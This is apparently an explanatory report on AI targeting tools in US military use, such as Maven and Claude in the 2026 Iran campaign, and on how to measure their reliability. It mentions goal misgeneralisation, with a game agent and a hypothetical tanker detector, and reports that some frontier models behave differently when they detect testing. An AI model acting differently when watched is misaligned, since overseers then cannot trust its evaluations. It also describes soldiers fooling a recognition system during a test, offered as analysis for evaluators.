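# Reliability and control standards for AI in military targeting, and proposals to fund a national reliability programme

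## How armed forces use AI to choose targets

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces decide what to attack, which weapon to use, and whether the law permits the attack. It used to be slow mainly because analysts had to review photographs, drone video and intercepted signals manually before passing their findings up a chain of officers. Since 2017 the United States has used artificial intelligence (AI) for a growing share of this analysis, and it relied on the results in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, which the US military calls Operation Epic Fury.

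Other armed forces are also adopting AI targeting software. NATO acquired a version of the main American system in March 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, and the Chinese military has sought comparable software through procurement requests. Israeli forces struck AI-recommended targets in Gaza, as the Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) notes. Most such software is an AI decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends targets to a person but does not release weapons. The Pentagon, the US Department of Defense (since September 2025 also the Department of War), has the best-documented example.

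### One target, from detection to damage assessment

Suppose an enemy crew has parked a truck-mounted missile launcher beside a warehouse at the edge of a town. The steps for targeting it largely follow those that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps rehearses in its Scarlet Dragon exercises. Probasco (2024) describes these exercises in *Building the Tech Coalition*, based on interviews and on watching one of them.

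Detection means finding possible targets in imagery, and AI does most of it. For example, an image-recognition model marks a shape in a satellite or drone image that resembles a launcher. Maven, the Pentagon's flagship project of this type, picks out objects in imagery and video and directs analysts to unusual activity in near real time, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress.

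An analyst then has to identify the object. The standard is positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object is a lawful military target. A decoy or a crane lorry may look much like a real target from above, so the analyst looks for a second source, such as intercepted radio traffic or a new drone pass. Software helps by overlaying the feeds, and a language model may suggest which enemy unit uses such equipment. Someone also has to determine the coordinates, because an error can send an accurate weapon to the wrong building.

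The next step is target nomination, which means proposing a person, object or place as a possible target before anyone approves a strike. The launcher goes on a list, and planners rank it against the other entries. Software did much of this work before the Iran campaign. Two unnamed sources told the Washington Post that Maven had generated hundreds of possible targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance, according to News' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026).

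Officers and military lawyers review the nomination. They ask whether the launcher is a lawful target, whether it is on or near a site that the force has put off limits, and how much a strike would harm civilians. They also ask whether people work in the warehouse, at what hours, and whether a smaller warhead would spare it. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. AI's role in this step is the hardest to determine from public sources, although the Brennan Center cites reports that the Pentagon uses AI even to evaluate whether a target is legal.

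A commander with the necessary authority approves or refuses the strike. If the commander approves, a firing unit carries it out. In Probasco's account, the software supports this whole chain, from the analyst's request through the commander's decision to the firing unit. Analysts then study new images to judge whether the strike worked, which is called battle damage assessment. The Post's sources said that the AI tools were also used for this. A wrong assessment can leave a working launcher in use or lead to a second strike on the same street against one already destroyed.

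People make the formal decisions in the middle of this sequence, but they rely on information from the earlier steps. If a model labels a crane lorry as a launcher and the analyst misses the error, the lawyers will review the strike as if the target were a launcher. Probasco writes that without the software, staff collect data, seek permission and match munitions by hand, which also leaves plenty of room for error.

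### Image recognition, language models and autonomous weapons

Reports that "AI" chose a target can refer to quite different technologies. Image-recognition models are the oldest used in targeting. Developers train them on labelled pictures, millions in Maven's case, to draw a box round a vehicle and assign it a category. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, contrast such narrow systems, which do one job and stay fixed after fielding, with generative models, which do many tasks and change constantly. They conclude that testing a system once and then deploying it indefinitely no longer works.

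The most important generative models here are language models such as Anthropic's Claude, which write summaries, explanations and plans. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* retells Wired's account of demonstrations by Palantir, the data-analytics company that builds Maven's main platform. In one demonstration, software alerts an analyst to unusual enemy activity in radar or satellite imagery. The analyst asks a chatbot what unit this might be, and it replies that the pattern of equipment fits an armoured battalion. The analyst can send a reconnaissance drone for more pictures, then ask the chatbot for "courses of action". It offers several, including an airstrike, long-range artillery and a ground team, which go to a commander. After the commander picks one, the model helps plan troop routes and assign jamming equipment.

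In that case, the commander receives a written proposal with much of the interpretation already done. Some intelligence products may no longer pass through an analyst. Tom's Hardware reports that Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery for the US government, said Maven would begin sending commanders "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence by June 2026. That plan concerned reports, not the approval of strikes, which is a separate step.

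An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without a person approving each one. For example, a drone that patrols a valley, recognises a launcher and dives on it without human approval is an autonomous weapon. When the same recognition model runs on an analyst's screen, it is decision support. The distinction depends on how the weapon is released and indicates little about the quality of the recognition. The Brennan Center explains that the Pentagon's directive does not ban autonomous weapons but requires senior officials to review them first.

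Maven is a decision-support system that includes image recognition and a language model. Palantir, its vendor, says the software makes no lethal decisions and that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to the Reuters report in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). That statement describes who has authority, which is a separate matter from how much that person can check in the time available.

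### The Maven Smart System

Project Maven began in 2017, when Deputy Defense Secretary Robert Work set up a team to bring machine learning into military operations and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. The team first worked on drone video. In his *Written Statement for the Record* to a House subcommittee in May, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley (2026), said analysts had been spending sixteen-hour days searching the feeds for tiny anomalies. Google, the original technology partner, withdrew in 2018 after employees protested. Palantir took over and built a full command-and-control platform, the Maven Smart System.

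Much of the platform's development took place at the 18th Airborne Corps. Soldiers and at least 21 software and AI companies worked in 90-day cycles of development, testing and feedback, timed to match military exercises. According to Probasco, when soldiers noticed that an algorithm was doing worse as the weather changed, they told the developers, who improved it.

Palantir's public demonstrations show a platform that draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data. The Brennan Center also lists social media and material from commercial data brokers. According to Tom's Hardware, yellow boxes on the screen mark potential targets, and blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. A function called AI Asset Tasking Recommender then proposes which weapons platform and munition to use for each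 target. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior US officials have said Maven helped choose both priority targets and weapons in Iran.

Stanley demonstrated the sequence at a Palantir event in March 2026, turning a detection into a target with a left click, a right click and another left click. He remarked that the same work had once taken hours. *Killen mit KI*, published by the Swiss news site Watson, objected that a single platform concentrates risk along with convenience, and that the change removes the rule that several people look at each case. The second objection is hard to reconcile with Probasco's description, in which approval by the chain of command remains a step in the workflow. The first is stronger. Stanley's office says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems,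 which leaves fewer independent systems that could reveal an error in shared data.

Claude came into military use through a partnership that Palantir and Anthropic announced in November 2024. It runs through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, which connects language models to a customer's data and gives the user a chat window. Claude received Impact Level 6 accreditation, which cleared it for classified environments. For the Iran strikes, US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East, used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios" (Wall Street Journal, quoted in Olson, 2026, *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*).

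The question in Olson's title has no public answer. In the first days of the war, the Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, wrote that the details of Claude's use were not public but that it was probably part of Maven, given earlier deployments. Journalists later reported that it was, but not whether it proposed targets from raw intelligence or mainly sorted and described what the image models had already found. The two jobs would need different tests. Claude's place in Maven is also not fixed. Hours before the bombing began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, after a dispute over the terms of military use. Kane and Chaudhry report that on 1 May the Pentagon increased the number of approved suppliers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) for its most highly classified networks from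 one to eight.

The Pentagon intends to keep Maven. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record by the end of September, which gives it a protected line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget plan. NGA's own Maven programme, which produces image-recognition models, is separate and already had that status in November 2024 (ExecutiveGov, 2024). Since 2022 NGA had handled the imagery work while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Feinberg moved oversight of the platform to the AI office and future contracts to the Army. Eight days before the deadline, Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, still described the change of status as an instruction and did not report that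 it was complete.

### What the reported numbers count

The most widely repeated figure is 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US campaign in Iran. It comes from a Washington Post story of 4 March 2026, whose opening, reprinted in The News International's *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), clearly states that these were targets struck. A primary school in Minab was among the places hit that day. The Post's sources said the software had proposed "hundreds" of targets. Kane and Chaudhry cite the same story when they state that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets, but this treats the number of targets struck as the number the software proposed. By the Post's account, people may have found many of the targets in other ways.

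The figures for the longer campaign are official. In a written statement of 14 May, Stanley gave the total as "upwards of 13,000 targets", and on 22 September he told a conference that US forces had struck 13,000 in 38 days. That averages about 340 a day, roughly a third of the opening rate. Others report the figure slightly less precisely. Kane and Chaudhry write of 13,000 strikes, although one target can be struck several times, and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, says the total was reached after one month. Stanley credits Maven and a companion data platform with enabling the attacks, but does not say how many of the 13,000 targets the software nominated first.

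The claim that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour began as an ambition for human decisions, and neither version is a measured wartime rate. In August 2024 Probasco described a hope among Army leaders that units might make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. In 2025 MeriTalk quoted Whitworth repeating this as a "new vision". By March 2026 Tom's Hardware, relying on a report in The Register, reported that Whitworth had said Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour.

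Probasco also reports the staffing comparison, in which the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's time-critical targeting cell, which had more than 2,000. The comparison is based on the corps's development work before 2024, not on what happened over Iran. It measured efficiency, the standard by which General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged its progress. It does not show whether the smaller cell chose better or worse targets. If a cell of 20 people were to make 1,000 decisions an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

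Official claims about speed and reach also need care. In his statement, Stanley describes targeting timelines shrinking "from days into seconds" and, within two pages, the time needed to synchronise targeting in the Middle East falling from weeks to hours. These are presumably different tasks, but he defines neither. He also reports a fourfold rise in users since February, to more than 50,000, but James Mazol, another senior Pentagon official, put the number at about 50,000 already in January and over 100,000 by September. The published figures all describe volume, staffing or speed, and none gives the share of nominations that were wrong. They fit the account of Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, who told O'Connor that the military deploys such systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible.

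### The offices that build, test and audit these systems

The Chief Digital and AI Office, now responsible for Maven, leads the Pentagon's adoption of AI and sets policy for its responsible use. The Pentagon created the office in late 2021 by merging several data and AI organisations, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*. Since August 2025 it has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 but left its programmes unchanged, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*.

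The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees the testing of weapons and other major systems under realistic conditions. The Brennan Center reports that the Pentagon has halved that office's staff. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds high-risk research whose military use may be years away. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluates commercial frontier models, largely through voluntary agreements with their developers.

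For its October review, GAO surveyed officials about ten military AI projects, out of 378 uses of AI that the Pentagon had reported by February 2026. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an article in the Russian weekly Argumenty i Fakty, lists several of the ten: sensors that would let the Army's planned XM30 fighting vehicle spot and track drones, target recognition for unmanned naval craft, and a network of AI agents to help Marine units make decisions when they have lost contact with headquarters. The sample therefore extends well beyond decision-support systems like Maven.

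KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on six of the ten projects said their teams had identified risks in operational use. This is not necessarily a bad sign, since teams that look for risks should find some. But four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and the ten were hand-picked, so these counts cannot be used to estimate rates across the department. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the division that promotes responsible AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's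 plan for responsible AI were still incomplete in April. Officials told the Government Accountability Office that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies.

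## What reliability means for a targeting tool and how it is measured

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its required job, under stated conditions, for a stated period or number of uses. The claim that Maven is reliable means little until somebody specifies the job, the conditions and the period. The published figures from the Iran campaign don't help much in assessing that claim because they leave out errors.

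### The job, the conditions and the period

A tester can score a tool only on tasks that have right and wrong answers. "Find lawful targets" is too broad, because lawfulness depends on facts that no image shows, such as who works in a building and what advantage the commander expects from hitting it. "Mark every truck-mounted launcher in this image and give its position to within ten metres" is narrow enough to score. But a tool can do that task perfectly and still contribute to an unlawful strike if nobody does the remaining legal checks.

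The conditions include places, sensors, data, tempo and enemy behaviour. They matter a great deal for software that learns from examples, because its performance can fall sharply after a change that a person would find trivial. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described such a case to Defense One, reported in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental program had learned to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, it then had to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about a quarter of the time.

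Maven has had similar trouble. US officials told Bloomberg that its accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can change the landscape abruptly, and that snow, dense foliage and decoys also hinder it (Newswav's *‘We want to use it for everything’* repeats the account). This figure is hard to use without knowing whether it counts missed vehicles, false alerts or both, but such a large drop means that a reliability figure from one landscape can't be assumed to hold in another.

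Training a model on varied data can make it more reliable, but does not guarantee that it will work well in every setting the data covers. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, describe how developers might train a model on many kinds of terrain but test it only in temperate Europe. As they repeatedly adjust the model to fit the European test, it may do worse in the tropics, even though its training data covered them.

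The natural unit of use for a nomination tool is one nomination, and small failure rates add up quickly over many nominations. A tool that is right in 99.9% of nominations has about a 71% chance of making 340 without an error. US forces struck roughly that many targets a day, on average, in Iran. Over 13,000 nominations, the tool would be wrong about 13 times.

A reliability claim is also valid only until the tool changes. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices, mostly from the United States, Britain and NATO, and found that established methods treat test evidence as valid until somebody declares a change to the system. That assumption is weaker for agentic AI, which is software that plans and carries out a series of steps towards a goal, because an agent that remembers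 earlier sessions can behave differently a month later even if its version number is the same.

### What counts as a failure

The simplest failure is misidentifying an object, such as labelling a crane lorry as a launcher. The tool may also identify an object correctly but give the wrong location. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski, 2022) describes a related error it calls misassociation, in which a drone follows a correctly identified fighter's vehicle, a civilian vehicle takes its place on the screen, and nobody notices the swap. A more accurate weapon does not help in such cases, because it is still aimed at the wrong object or location.

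It is harder to tell from an image that a building's recorded status is out of date, because the building may look exactly as it did when it was a barracks. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into ageing US target databases. In one case, a note identifying a site as a school was not acted on. Nominating that site as a target would have been wrong even if image recognition had worked perfectly.

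Missing a target is also a failure, since an undetected launcher may go on to harm the force's own soldiers or people in the town it fires at. A tester who counts only false alerts will favour a tool that rarely issues alerts. Finally, a tool may overstate how likely its answers are to be right. The Air Force program's stated success rate was 90%, but its actual rate was nearer 25%.

Official language covers only some of the errors a targeting tool can make. The US government's *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018) quotes the Pentagon's definition of an "unintended engagement", which is a use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. This excludes a launcher the tool misses and a false nomination that an analyst rejects. It also does not clearly cover a school that a crew hits deliberately because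 they believe it is a barracks. A reliability measure for a tool that nominates targets has to count all of these errors.

### Accuracy, robustness, calibration and security

Average accuracy is the share of test cases a tool gets right, so it depends on which cases are in the test. Suppose a tool is right on 98% of 900 images of farmland and on 30% of 100 images of desert. Its average accuracy is 91%, but a unit using it in the desert would get wrong answers about 70% of the time.

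Averages also hide whether errors follow a pattern. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents in general, drawing on aviation, nuclear power and car safety. It divides reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and measures each separately from accuracy. To measure consistency, the researchers run every task several times, calculate the success rate *p*, and score the task as (2*p* − 1)². A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. It makes sense to give consistent failure a high score because analysts can work around a tool that never detects launchers under camouflage nets, but not around one that misses half of all launchers at random. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, the researchers found that recent gains in capability had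 brought only small gains in reliability.

Robustness is the ability to keep performing when conditions change. Rabanser and colleagues measure it by dividing accuracy under altered conditions by accuracy under normal ones, with a maximum score of 1. A tool that is right 40% of the time in both clear air and dust scores 1, even though it is too inaccurate for any commander to rely on. A tool with low robustness may still be very reliable if its users keep it within the conditions it was tested for.

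Calibration means that stated confidence matches the actual rate of success. A tool that reports 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is well calibrated but not very reliable. Another may be right 99% of the time while reporting 70%, which wastes analysts' effort but does little other damage. Overconfidence is the dangerous direction, since a busy staff may take a second look only at nominations with low scores. "It was confidently wrong," Simpson said of the Air Force program, in a quotation that Military Times repeats. (Military Times places the 25% result in "real conditions", but Defense One described a test.)

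Security concerns deliberate interference. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) describes a test by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which eight Marines tried to get past a system trained to recognise Marines by observing them. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. The system failed to detect them, though it could have earned an excellent score in a test where Marines simply walked about. Rabanser and colleagues leave hostile attacks out of their definition of reliability, which makes sense for a booking agent or a coding assistant. In war, however, enemy deception is part of the normal operating conditions, so anyone who claims that a targeting tool is reliable has to state which kinds of deception the claim covers.

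### When greater capability makes results worse

Alignment means that a system pursues the objective its operators intend. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, treats it as related to reliability but separate from it. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) argues that greater capability normally improves a system that is merely weak, but can make things worse if the system has learned the wrong objective. For example, a targeting system that has learned to look for the wrong things will get better at finding them as it becomes more capable.

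In the paper's clearest example, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin in a computer game, where the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the right-hand end. It had learned to go right, which had worked as well as going for the coin in every training level.

A targeting model could make the same mistake. Suppose that every launcher in the training images stands next to a fuel tanker, and the model learns to detect tankers instead. It would do very well on similar images. But in a district with 100 civilian tankers and no launchers, a weak version that detects half the tankers would nominate 50 of them as targets, while an improved version that detects 95% would nominate 95.

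This failure fits the definition of unreliability, since the job was to find launchers and the model fails at it. A test with tankers parked on their own would reveal the failure. Keeping alignment separate is still useful in practice because more training on the same images strengthens the wrong rule, and good scores on those images do not reveal the problem. CNAS adds that errors from a wrong objective tend to go in the same direction and so accumulate, whereas an unreliable system may correct some of its own mistakes. Some frontier models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which is a further complication.

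*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a Cipher Brief article by a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, argues that high-quality, high-performing AI is the safest AI. This conflicts with the earlier position only if "quality" means capability in general. The article calls for evaluators to score quality statistically against the conditions of a particular mission and to approve each use separately, with no general approval. Measured that way, the tanker-finder is a poor model in any district with civilian tankers, however well it detects tankers.

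The CNAS argument also applies only if the system has learned a wrong objective. Its evidence comes from games, robotics and commercial language models, so it makes the danger credible for targeting but does not show how common it is there.

### Why most alerts can be wrong

Even a tool with the right objective and good test scores can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects in a region, of which 100 are military. Its sensitivity, the share of military objects that it flags, is 95%. Its specificity, the share of civilian objects that it does not flag, is 98%. The tool flags 95 of the military objects and 198 (2%) of the 9,900 civilian objects. Analysts therefore receive 293 alerts, of which only 95, about 32%, are correct.

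Overall accuracy does not reveal this. The tool classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 objects correctly, or 98%, but a program that never flagged anything would classify 9,900 correctly, or 99%.

The cause is the rarity of the targets. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the results change as follows:

| Military objects among 10,000 | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
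|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 200 | 5% |
| 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 180 | 84% |
| 5,000 | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |

This tool would look very accurate on an exercise range where half the vehicles are military, but in a city it would mostly send analysts after civilian objects. The share of alerts that are right can also fall during a campaign, even though the software has not changed, because the enemy's launchers become rarer as a force destroys them. For nine alerts in ten to be right in the original example, specificity would have to rise from 98% to about 99.9%.

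Human review can stop these false alerts from becoming wrong strikes. A second sensor can also help filter them out. If it has the same sensitivity and specificity as the first tool, and its errors are independent of the first tool's, about 90 of the true alerts and only four of the false ones pass both checks. This improvement depends almost entirely on the errors being independent. A good decoy may fool both sensors, and two tools that use the same old database will repeat its mistakes.

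Linking tools in sequence lowers overall reliability. If detection, identification, location and status checking each succeed 98% of the time, and no step corrects another's errors, all four succeed only about 92% of the time. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes targeting software as a chain of algorithms that feed into one another, each with its own flaws. The institute published *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* jointly with the monitoring group Airwars.

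### How much testing a claim needs

Suppose a supplier claims that a tool is 99% reliable, and the buyer wants to test the claim by running trials and accepting no failures. If the tool's true reliability is *R*, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials in a row is *R* multiplied by itself *n* times, or *R*ⁿ. The buyer wants a tool that falls short of the claim to have little chance of passing. For a confidence level *C*, that means choosing *n* so that *R*ⁿ is no more than 1 − *C*. Solving for *n* gives

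*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*)

With *C* at 95% and *R* at 99%, the buyer needs 299 trials without a failure. For 99.9% reliability, the number is 2,995. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials is about three divided by the claimed failure rate, so roughly 300 for one in 100 and 3,000 for one in 1,000. If the tool fails once, the buyer can still establish 99% reliability, but only if the test plan allowed for one failure from the start, which takes 473 trials.

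Testing alone cannot demonstrate the level of reliability expected in aviation. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. By the same rule of thumb, demonstrating this would take about three billion hours without such an error. Aircraft engineers can also draw on their understanding of the design. CNAS points out that they can check what conventional software will do by tracing its explicit rules. A neural network has no such rules to read, because its behaviour comes from as many as trillions of learned numbers. Buyers of targeting models therefore depend heavily on testing, which supports only fairly modest claims about reliability.

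Even those claims require independent trials, and images of military equipment rarely are. A tester may have 3,000 pictures that show only 100 sites, with 30 frames from each. If the tool mistakes a grain silo for a missile in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians express this likeness as a correlation within the group and adjust the sample with a divisor:

1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*

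Here *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* the correlation. With groups of 30 and a correlation of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 3,000 pictures provide as much evidence as about 441 independent ones. If the tool gets every picture right, the tester can claim roughly 99.3% reliability (about one failure in 150), rather than the 99.9% (one in 1,000) that 3,000 independent pictures would have supported.

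Taking more frames of the same sites hardly helps, because at this correlation 100 sites can never provide more evidence than 500 independent frames. To support the claim of 99.9%, the tester needs about 680 sites with 30 frames each.

Richard and colleagues describe the same weakness in tests of agents, where each step shapes the next and an early error affects every later step. Correlated errors make the uncertainty look smaller than it is, even if the average result is about right. Running more trials also doesn't make up for testing under the wrong conditions. For example, a perfect record on 299 independent images from Nevada supports a claim only about places like Nevada.

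### How low the failure rate should be

After a tool's failure rate is measured, someone still has to decide whether it is acceptable. One approach, used in aviation, is to set the limit according to the consequences of failure. The limit would then be stricter for a launcher beside an occupied warehouse than for one alone in the desert, even if the tool recognises both equally well.

It is hard to capture the consequences of failure in a single score. Rabanser and colleagues calculate a safety score by multiplying the probability that a system breaks a constraint by the average severity of the breach, where low severity counts as 0.25 and high severity as 1, and subtracting the result from 1. A tool that causes a disaster in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, while one that makes a minor breach in 10% of tasks scores 0.975 and so ranks as less safe. They keep safety out of their overall reliability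 average because averaging hides rare disasters, and they treat any decline in safety as a hard constraint. The example suggests that the safety score needs the same caution, because it can also hide rare disasters.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon developed an autonomous munition called LOCAAS to hunt for missile launchers, but never fielded it. The weapon could fly up to 70 miles and then search 62 square miles, or a larger area if it flew a shorter distance. Robert Work, the former deputy defense secretary who set up Project Maven, writes in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that the tests succeeded, but leaders thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially with a larger search area or a longer mission. A weapon that searches more ground encounters more objects it could mistake for a launcher,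 so more false alerts are likely.

Other forces have reportedly tolerated much higher error rates. chorrocks reports in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain* that Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine +972 that the army accepted a known error rate of about 10% for Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. At its peak, Lavender's list held about 37,000 men. If the error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of them were listed by mistake.

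The law of armed conflict sets no acceptable failure rate, although a legislature could write one into statute. Attackers have to take feasible precautions in each attack, so a good average does not excuse firing at a building when there is reason to doubt what it is. Complying with the law can still require measurement. Work proposed in the CNAS paper that anyone who authorises the use of such a weapon must have enough information about its expected performance to judge whether the attack is lawful. A commander without a failure rate for the relevant conditions would struggle to meet that test.

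### The human baseline

Many people find it more natural to ask whether the machine does better than the people it assists. The best-known argument of this kind is Work's, in the same paper. He wrote that, in an analysis of operations in Afghanistan, target misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties US forces inflicted, and that people made most of those errors. He argued that AI could reduce these errors by telling targets apart better, at least in some domains such as air defence. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, repeated the argument in 2026 in The Western Journal's *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*.

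Work's footnote cites an email from Larry Lewis, an analyst at CNA, and his paper *Redefining Human Control* (CNA, 2018). CNA is a research organisation that studies operations for the US military. Lewis had examined more than 1,000 incidents in Afghanistan. In half of them, according to the footnote, the person who decided to fire had mistaken civilians for a lawful target.

That finding is about incidents, but Work's main text and the CNA paper both refer to half of the casualties, and Lynch refers to half of the civilians killed. The three versions agree only if misidentifications harmed about as many people per incident as other causes did. The sources also describe the sample differently. Crootof attributes the finding to a study of more than 2,000 incidents, but Lewis and Ilachinski give about 2,000 as the total for all of CNA's work on civilian harm, which also covers Iraq, Syria,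 Somalia and Yemen.

The finding still shows that misidentification was a major cause of civilian harm in Afghanistan. This surprised the military, which had assumed that most of the victims were bystanders near real targets. But the finding can't serve as a human baseline, because it measures the share of harm caused by misidentification, not how often soldiers made that error. Suppose that soldiers misidentified civilians 500 times. If they made 10,000 decisions to fire, their error rate was 5%. If they made 100,000, it was 0.5%. A tool could be more accurate than the soldiers in the first case but much less accurate than those in the second. Showing that a tool's error rate is below 5% takes 59 independent trials without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.5% takes 598.

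Lewis and Ilachinski define a rate that is closer to what is needed, the share of all strikes that harm civilians. CNA tracked such rates for the NATO-led force in Afghanistan. In January 2011 its analysts noticed that the rates were rising for several types of operation and warned the headquarters. The headquarters changed its procedures, and the rates fell again. Earlier changes had reduced civilian harm by 20% within a year. Because human performance changes in this way, a tool that harms civilians less often than a careless force may still do so more often than a careful one.

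The individual cases also make it hard to say how many of these errors better recognition would have prevented. In Uruzgan province in February 2010, imagery analysts watching a convoy on drone video reported children in it, so software that spotted the children would have repeated what the analysts already knew. The drone's crew did not pass the report on to the troops on the ground, who believed the vehicles were about to attack them. Helicopters fired, causing 23 civilian casualties.

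Some errors attributed to people began with a machine. CNA's examples of fallible human judgment include the Patriot battery that shot down a US Navy jet over Iraq in 2003. The system had misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile, and the operator failed to check the available information. Work and Crootof draw opposite lessons from the USS Vincennes's destruction of an Iranian airliner in 1988. Work blames overloaded commanders and thinks better automation might have helped them, whereas Crootof blames the crew's deference to a combat system that had labelled the airliner as a fighter.

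A fair comparison would therefore give the same cases, under the same conditions, to teams with and without the tool, and count both false nominations and missed targets. CNA similarly recommends that states compare an autonomous weapon's rate of inadvertent engagements with that of other weapons. If the autonomous weapon's rate is lower, CNA suggests, using it might even count as one of the feasible precautions that the law requires. Human performance is a sensible baseline for a minimum standard, and the Afghan figure is a reason to look for that baseline, though it does not provide one.

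### Errors that an average hides

A tool could beat the human average and still be unacceptable if its errors fall disproportionately on one group of people or one kind of site. In the earlier example, the tool wrongly flagged 198 of 9,900 civilian objects. If 100 of the 9,900 were schools with walled yards, which resemble barracks from above, the tool might flag 60 of the schools and only 138 of the other 9,800 objects. Its specificity would still be 98%, even though it wrongly flagged most of the schools.

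An official average error rate for a whole campaign could also hide errors concentrated in one type of target. Klare reports a White House count from 8 April of more than 13,000 targets struck in Iran, including about 1,450 industrial targets. At a hypothetical error rate of 1%, about 130 of all the targets would be wrong. Those errors could be spread evenly, or they could all be in strikes on industry, in which case about 9% of those strikes would have hit the wrong thing.

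Testers can measure performance separately for each kind of site, which Richard and colleagues list as a separate testing dimension called differential performance. Establishing 99% reliability for 20 kinds of site takes 299 trials for each, or 5,980 in all, and dividing each kind further by terrain and sensor soon raises the total into the tens of thousands. Testers could reasonably focus most of their effort where mistakes would be worst.

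There may not be enough examples of some of those places. Hospitals often display a red cross or red crescent, and Lewis and Ilachinski suggest training software to look for such symbols, which human operators can miss, especially on infrared sensors, where colours are hard to tell apart. But a region may have only a dozen hospitals. If the tool handles all twelve correctly, the tester can be 95% confident only that its reliability for hospitals is above about 78%.

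## Human control: checking, overriding and stopping the system

Reviewers can catch some of a tool's errors before anyone fires, so the risk to people near a target depends on the combined failure rate of the tool and its reviewers. How many errors the reviewers catch depends on human control, which here means the practical ability of responsible people to understand, refuse, correct and stop what a system does.

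### Control and approval

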